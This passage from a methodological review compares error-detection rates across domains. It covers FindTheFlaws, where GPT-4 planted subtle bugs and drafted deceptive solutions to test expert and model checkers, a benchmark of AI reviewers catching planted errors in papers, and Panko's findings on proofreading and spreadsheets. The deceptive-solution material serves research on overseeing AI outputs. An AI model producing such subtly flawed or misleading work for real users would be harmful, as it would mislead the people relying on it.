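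They rate AI systems on the same scales and compare the two profiles. In one of their examples, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. The system's average ability is higher than the question's average demand, so someone comparing only the averages would expect it to succeed.

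A profile can also describe the programmer and the fact-checker, because error A requires knowledge of programming and error B requires knowledge of history. But the 18 scales were designed for answering questions and may not work equally well for finding errors. A profile for planted errors might include the knowledge, inference steps and lookups required, and the distance between the passages a reader has to compare.

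However, a profile often leaves two errors unranked. The binary search needs more inference steps than Curie's year but fewer lookups. To combine steps and lookups into one score, someone has to decide how many steps a lookup is worth. Curie's year scores 3 if a lookup is worth two steps, which makes it the least subtle of the three running errors, but it scores 6 and becomes the subtlest if a lookup is worth five.

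A single score makes sense when the purpose of the study determines the weights. An editor who pays fact-checkers by the hour could convert both steps and lookups into minutes. A general comparison of code, mathematics and factual text gives no obvious reason to prefer one set of weights, so it is better to publish the profile and let readers apply their own.

A study that compares detection rates across domains should report:

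- the rule for a catch, the time limit, the tools and the share of items that were flawed, separately for each domain;
- the raters' qualifications in every domain they checked, and how many raters checked more than one;
- the edit distance, inference steps and lookups for each error, with the rules for counting them;
- the share of the reference panel that caught each error, the number of people who saw it, and who was on the panel;
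- the detection rate and the number of errors at each level of difficulty, along with how the researchers set the levels;
- the false alarm rate on sound items in each domain, and d′ if the raters' willingness to flag items differs;
- the time to detect each error, including the misses, and the time needed to check a comparable sound version;
- the linking design, the assumption it depends on, and whether the link holds for different kinds of rater;
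- a table showing which rater caught which error, so that others can look for reversals and recalculate the rates with different weights.

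## What studies across several domains have found

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues collected long answers to difficult questions in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban. Experts marked the answers, or their individual sentences, as sound or flawed. For most of the collection, the researchers also measured how often another expert agreed. Lawyers checked the legal answers and clinicians checked the medical ones, so those domains had no human raters in common. Only language models judged all the material.

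### Where the errors came from

GPT-4 planted the Python errors by adding a subtle bug to correct solutions to programming contest problems. The researchers ran test cases to confirm that each altered program failed. They kept 325 bugs that GPT-4 had missed when asked whether the program worked, and added correct programs for 325 other problems.

GPT-4 also corrupted 95 expert solutions to problems in mathematics, physics, engineering, computing and finance, and the researchers checked each change by hand. In four cases the faulty reasoning still led to the right answer. GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions to a set of graduate-level science questions, and experts tried to make the solutions more convincing. The experts changed 165 of the drafts and accepted the other 33 unchanged.

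The remaining errors weren't planted. For the medical set, Recchia and colleagues chose 319 exam questions so that 80% of GPT-4's answers were wrong, and asked clinicians to evaluate its explanations. For law, surgery and Lojban, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each argued for both possible answers to every question, so half the arguments defended a wrong answer. Experts then marked the faulty sentences.

### How often experts caught the errors

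Each item in this table is a sentence in the law, surgery and Lojban rows, and a whole answer, program or argument in the other rows. An error counts as explained if the expert's account of it matched a reference description.

| Material | Flawed items rejected (95% interval) | Sound items rejected | d′ | Errors explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 44% (37–52%) | 8% | 1.3 | 34% |
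| Python programs | 98% (96–99%) | 1% | 4.4 | No reference |
| Arguments about Python programs | 92% (90–94%) | 7% | 2.9 | 60% |
| Law | 82% (73–91%) | 4% | 2.7 | 59% |
| Lojban | 87% (83–90%) | 1% | 3.4 | 87% |
| Surgery | 90% (85–95%) | 9% | 2.6 | 85% |

The three sentence-level sets rank differently by detection rate and by d′. Surgery has the highest detection rate but the lowest d′, because the surgical experts also rejected more of the sound sentences. The intervals for the three detection rates overlap, so their order is uncertain.

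Law and Lojban are five points apart when a rejection is enough, but 28 points apart when the expert also has to explain the error. Lojban's explicit grammatical rules may make it easier for two experts to describe an error the same way. A language model decided whether the descriptions matched, so some of the legal mismatches may just be differences in wording.

Experts did worst at explaining flaws in arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for bad reasons, matching the reference explanation in only 26% of these cases. Much of that low rate comes from how the researchers built the reference. Usually only one of the two annotators had noticed a flaw. That annotator's comments became the reference, and the other's became the baseline.

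The corrupted expert solutions and the graduate-level science questions have no human baseline. Instead, Recchia and colleagues gave a language model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the reference in 93% of the corrupted expert solutions and 74% of the science solutions. These figures aren't comparable to the human ones, because the model only had to compare two versions, but they suggest that the location of the first error was debatable in some of the science solutions.

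It isn't clear which model produced the substitutes. The text of the extended paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of its captions names o3-mini, and the shorter version that Recchia and colleagues published at the AAAI-26 conference names o3.

### What differed besides the domain

Experts rejected 90% of the flawed sentences about surgery but only 44% of the flawed medical exam answers. This 46-point gap within medicine is much larger than the eight-point gap between surgery and law.

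One likely reason is that some of the medical exam answers were disputed. The clinicians who labelled them agreed with the answer key only 51% to 59% of the time. The researchers set aside 97 questions on which neither of the two assigned clinicians had chosen the official answer. On the remaining 222, the two clinicians chose the same answer only 52% of the time. The exam was American, but most of the clinicians practised in the UK, so some "missed" errors may reflect differences in medical practice.

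The surgical set had much more reliable labels because the researchers kept a sentence only if both reviewers had found a problem with it or neither had. This removed about 20% of the sentences, probably including many of the subtlest errors, since a subtle error might be noticed by only one reviewer.

The surgical baseline was also the majority vote of three clinicians, while the exam baseline came from one clinician per answer. If three independent clinicians each caught 80% of the flawed sentences, their majority vote would catch 90%. The true individual rate is probably between 80% and 90%, since clinicians tend to miss some of the same errors.

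The effect of choosing items that GPT-4 struggled with is harder to assess. Programmers caught 98% of a set of Python bugs that GPT-4 had missed entirely, so the selection didn't make those bugs hard for them. The medical questions were hard for both GPT-4 and the clinicians, but without an unselected set of exam questions for comparison, we can't tell how much of that difficulty came from the selection.

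Detection rates also depend on whether experts judge single sentences or whole answers. Suppose an expert catches 87% of flawed sentences, and a flawed answer contains two of them. If the expert's chances of catching each one are independent, the expert will catch at least one 98% of the time. Lojban would then have the same detection rate as Python, even though neither the errors nor the experts had changed. The false alarm rate would also rise.

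Raters also had different amounts of time and different tools. The clinicians who labelled the exam answers spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could search online. The programmers had to support each verdict with one test case that the program failed if they called it wrong, or four that it passed if they called it correct. Having to produce a failing case could itself improve detection, because it makes raters try the program on particular inputs.

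What the raters knew about the material may also have mattered. For the last 170 medical questions, Recchia and colleagues told the labelling clinicians that GPT-4 was right only 20% of the time. One clinician, who judged the whole set, agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the earlier questions and 58% of the later ones. The other clinicians' agreement stayed at about 54%. The questions also changed, so the warning may not have caused the drop. This comparison and the 29-minute median describe the people who set the reference labels, while the 44% detection rate comes from separate validators.

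The share of flawed items can't explain the low medical detection rate. In the baseline data, 72% of the exam answers were flawed, compared with 23% of the surgical sentences. People usually miss more errors when errors are rare, so this difference should have raised the detection rate for the exam answers.

### The same models in law and medicine

Language models judged both the legal and the medical material, which removes the change of raters. Two of them had opposite results:

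| Model | Flawed legal sentences rejected | Flawed medical answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% (75–88%) | 56% (49–64%) |
| o3-mini | 48% (29–68%) | 78% (72–85%) |

For each model, the intervals for law and medicine don't overlap. The order of the two detection rates is reversed between the models, as it is between the hypothetical programmer and fact-checker, so no single order of difficulty fits both models.

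False alarms complicate this result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 19% of the sound legal sentences but only 6% of the sound medical answers, and its d′, which accounts for these false alarms, is about 1.7 in both domains. Its higher detection rate in law therefore seems to come mainly from a greater tendency to reject legal sentences. For o3-mini, d′ is about 1.4 in law and 3.2 in medicine, with the usual correction applied because it rejected no sound medical answers. Measured by d′, the domains no longer rank in clearly opposite orders for the two models, but only o3-mini has a large gap between them.

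The reversal returns when the models have to explain the errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained 80% of the legal errors and 36% of the medical ones, while o3-mini explained 46% of the legal errors and 66% of the medical ones. The intervals for o3-mini overlap slightly. A Claude model graded the explanations, and it may have scored those in its own style higher.

The legal set contains only ten questions, so a few unusual ones could affect these results. The models also judged sentences in law and whole answers in medicine. Both models are old, and newer ones might perform differently. Still, Recchia and colleagues had the same detectors check both sets of errors, and the results are hard to reconcile with one scale of subtlety.

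### Four types of error in the same papers

Zubeldia and colleagues avoided many of these differences by planting several types of error in each paper and giving every AI reviewer the whole paper. They used 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, none longer than 20 pages. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies. Each altered copy contained one error from each of four categories: citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 177 errors in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning.

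Three leading language models, each run with a short and a long prompt, made up six of the twelve reviewers. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, made up two more with the same prompts. The other four were three publicly available reviewing systems and the team's own system, Skepthical, which uses models from three companies and has a separate module for each category of error. This design closely matches the benchmark's categories, although the team finalized the version it tested before selecting the papers.

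This table shows the percentage of errors caught by Skepthical and by the reviewers with the long prompt, with the half-width of each 95% interval:

| Papers and reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: Skepthical | 47 ± 13 | 80 ± 11 | 74 ± 10 | 82 ± 9 |
| Astrophysics: GPT-5.5 | 18 ± 9 | 80 ± 12 | 76 ± 12 | 73 ± 11 |
| Astrophysics: Claude Code | 27 ± 11 | 91 ± 8 | 71 ± 14 | 56 ± 16 |
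| Astrophysics: Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 ± 12 | 79 ± 12 | 55 ± 16 | 58 ± 18 |
| Astrophysics: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 ± 8 | 58 ± 18 | 45 ± 19 | 36 ± 13 |
| Machine learning: Skepthical | 53 ± 12 | 91 ± 7 | 78 ± 11 | 84 ± 9 |
| Machine learning: GPT-5.5 | 58 ± 14 | 91 ± 8 | 91 ± 10 | 84 ± 9 |
| Machine learning: Claude Code | 60 ± 12 | 87 ± 14 | 71 ± 16 | 76 ± 13 |
| Machine learning: Claude Opus 4.7 | 58 ± 13 | 84 ± 11 | 78 ± 13 | 69 ± 11 |
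| Machine learning: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 ± 11 | 58 ± 13 | 62 ± 13 | 58 ± 7 |

A panel of three language models decided which errors each review had caught. For one paper, a member of the team judged the same 132 cases without seeing the panel's decisions and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had counted a catch that the team member rejected, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

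Some edits did not produce a clear error. In one paper, the edit removed "Schechter-like" from the description of a model, which made the sentence less specific but still true. A reviewer may be right to ignore such an edit. The automatic check confirmed that the edited paper compiled and that its citations were intact, but it could not establish whether the new text was wrong.

### False alarms in the benchmark

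Zubeldia and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of a reviewer's objections to clean papers that turn out to be false. Calculating d′ requires the share of sound items that a reviewer wrongly flags, so this rate can't be used for it. On the machine learning papers, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 objections were false with the short prompt, and nine of 69 were false with the long one. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 9% to 13% even though it made fewer false objections.

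In astrophysics, every reviewer's rate was below 9%, except for those of two small open-weights models. In machine learning, the three language models with the long prompt had rates of 12% to 23%, and the other reviewers' rates were below 10%. Skepthical's rates were 3% in astrophysics and 4% in machine learning.

Objections to mathematics were much less reliable than general objections. Excluding the small models, 30% of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general ones. A reviewer could therefore catch many mathematical errors partly by objecting to equations more often. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged whether these objections were false, so an error in that module could affect every reviewer's score.

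### Levels that mix subtlety with severity

The benchmark has equal numbers of "subtle", "clear" and "blatant" errors in each category, apart from the missing equations. Zubeldia and colleagues calibrated these labels only within each category, so the mix of difficulty may still differ between categories.

The labels also combine subtlety with severity. One "subtle" general error replaces "effect" with "affect", which many readers would spot and does almost no harm. A "clear" error gives an expanding phase the duration of a contracting phase. This error matters more, but a reader has to compare it with other passages to find it.

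In machine learning, the reviewers that caught more than a negligible number of errors found 71% of the subtle general errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. In astrophysics, the figures were 54%, 41% and 69%. The levels therefore don't rank errors by subtlety even within the general category. They worked better for citation errors, where detection rose from subtle to clear to blatant in both fields.

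### Whether the order of error types holds

Citation errors were usually the hardest to catch. They had the lowest detection rate for all nine reviewers in machine learning and for nine of the ten in astrophysics, excluding the two small models that caught almost nothing. The exception was Gemini with the short prompt, which caught 4% of citation errors and 2% of mathematical ones, a difference too small to be meaningful.

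The other three categories don't have a stable order. In astrophysics, Claude Code caught 91% of the numerical errors and 56% of the general ones, while Skepthical caught 80% and 82%. Skepthical's two-point difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't clearly reverse the order. But in paired comparisons, Claude Code was significantly better on numerical errors and Skepthical on general ones, so the gap between the categories depends on the reviewer.

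A much clearer reversal appears when the same model gets a different prompt. The short prompt only asks for a referee report. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested a concise prompt of 471 words that asks the model to check citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency:

| Model and prompt | Astrophysics: mathematics | Astrophysics: general | Machine learning: mathematics | Machine learning: general |
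|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, short | 2% | 27% | 11% | 29% |
| Gemini, concise | 40% | 11% | 80% | 36% |
| Claude Opus, short | 33% | 49% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Opus, concise | 52% | 44% | 86% | 61% |

Gemini and Claude Opus caught a larger share of the general errors with the short prompt, but a larger share of the mathematical errors with the concise prompt. The evidence for this reversal is strongest for Gemini in astrophysics. With the concise prompt, it caught 17 of 42 mathematical errors (Wilson interval 27% to 56%) and 5 of 45 general ones (5% to 23%). Its intervals with the short prompt don't overlap either, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance. For Claude Opus in astrophysics, the intervals are too wide to tell whether the reversal is chance. GPT-5.5 caught a larger share of the mathematical errors with both prompts.

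The concise prompt also made the models object more readily to equations. Gemini's false-positive rate in astrophysics rose from 7% to 27%, and mathematics accounted for most of the increase in false objections across the models. The models may have caught some of the additional errors because they objected more readily, but the instructions still changed which type of error the reviewer was more likely to miss.

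Reviewers with similar scores can also miss different errors of the same type. Of the 45 numerical errors in astrophysics, Skepthical missed nine and Claude Code missed four. The correlation between their results was about 0.04, which means they shared only one miss. With so few misses, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3, so these results can't show whether the two reviewers would rank the numerical errors in a similar order.

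### Running code and reading the cited papers

Some of the planted errors become obvious after a short calculation. One paper originally reported a speedup of about 200 times, from 13 hours to four minutes, and the edit changed four minutes to six. Dividing 13 hours by 200 gives 3.9 minutes, so six minutes doesn't fit. A reviewer that only reads the sentence, without doing the division, may miss the error.

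To measure the effect of tools, Zubeldia and colleagues compared Claude Code with a single call to the same model, using the same long prompt. In astrophysics papers, Claude Code caught 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% for the single call, and 71% of the mathematical errors, compared with 55%. Both differences were statistically significant. Neither was significant in machine learning papers, perhaps because they had fewer calculations to check. They had a median of five displayed equations, compared with 12 in the astrophysics papers.

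Having the tools made no difference unless the agent used them. With the long prompt, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers. With the short prompt, it wrote none and caught only 42% of the numerical errors, fewer than the 56% caught by a single call to the same model. If a study reports only which tools the raters had, readers could therefore miss a large difference in what the raters did.

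Catching citation errors often requires a tool that can check the cited paper. One edit replaced 14.3%, a figure taken from an earlier paper, with 16.5%. To catch the change, a reviewer has to know the original figure or look it up, as with the year of Curie's prize. Skepthical downloads cited papers and compares them with the claims. Claude Code could also have downloaded them but never did, according to its records.

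In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors, and no other reviewer in the main comparison caught more than 27%. In machine learning, it caught 53%. Given the long prompt, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Claude Code caught 58% to 60% of the machine learning errors without opening the cited papers.

The three language models with the long prompt caught 17% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. To explain the difference, Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude sort the errors by whether someone familiar with the field could reject them from memory. Claude put 14 of the 45 machine learning errors in that category, compared with four of the 45 in astrophysics. Reweighting the machine learning errors to match the astrophysics mix lowered the machine learning detection rate to 40%.

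The different mix therefore explains only about a quarter of the gap. The models also caught more citation errors within each group, probably because they know the machine learning literature better. If so, a citation error that is subtle in astrophysics may be easy for the same model to catch in machine learning, even if both errors change a single number.

Retrieval may not explain all of Skepthical's lead in astrophysics. Skepthical's reviews caught 21 citation errors, but its citation module identified only 11 of them, and other parts of the system found the rest. Comparing Skepthical with and without the module would give a better estimate of what retrieval adds.

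### Similar percentages in proofreading, code and spreadsheets

Some researchers have argued that people find errors at similar rates in different tasks. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, compared proofreading, code inspection and spreadsheet inspection. Proofreaders caught about 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that do, such as "love" for "live". People working alone caught 40% to 60% of the errors in code and 50% to 60% of those planted in spreadsheets. He described the spreadsheet rate as consistent with those for the other tasks.

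Both spelling examples have an edit distance of one character, but "love" is a real word and looks wrong only in context. So even in proofreading, the detection rate depends heavily on which errors a study includes.

The similarity between code and spreadsheets also depends on which experiments are compared. In his 2016 review, Panko reported that people inspecting code alone caught only 20% to 40% of errors, while the average for spreadsheets was 60%.

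Panko also found that people make errors at similar rates when writing code and building spreadsheets. In four large collections of industrial code, about 2% to 4% of lines on average contained an error, and people in spreadsheet experiments made errors in 3.9% of cells. Panko attributes such similarities to the tasks' comparable cognitive complexity. But that explanation needs a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the error rates, and a line of code doesn't obviously take as much thought as a spreadsheet cell.

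Detection rates vary far more among types of spreadsheet error than between these tasks. Panko gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing mistakes, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and almost zero for errors in the overall model, such as leaving out a cost.

Very different sets of errors can therefore have the same average detection rate. If people catch 90% of slips, 50% of formula errors and no modelling errors, a set with one slip for every three formula errors would have a detection rate of 60%. So would a set with two slips for every modelling error, even though people would miss all the modelling errors.

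The way researchers select errors could also make detection rates look similar across fields. The team that planted faults in seven small programs discarded those that too many or too few tests caught. If researchers in other fields also discard errors that nearly everyone or almost nobody finds, their detection rates will tend towards the middle, however subtle the natural errors in each field are.
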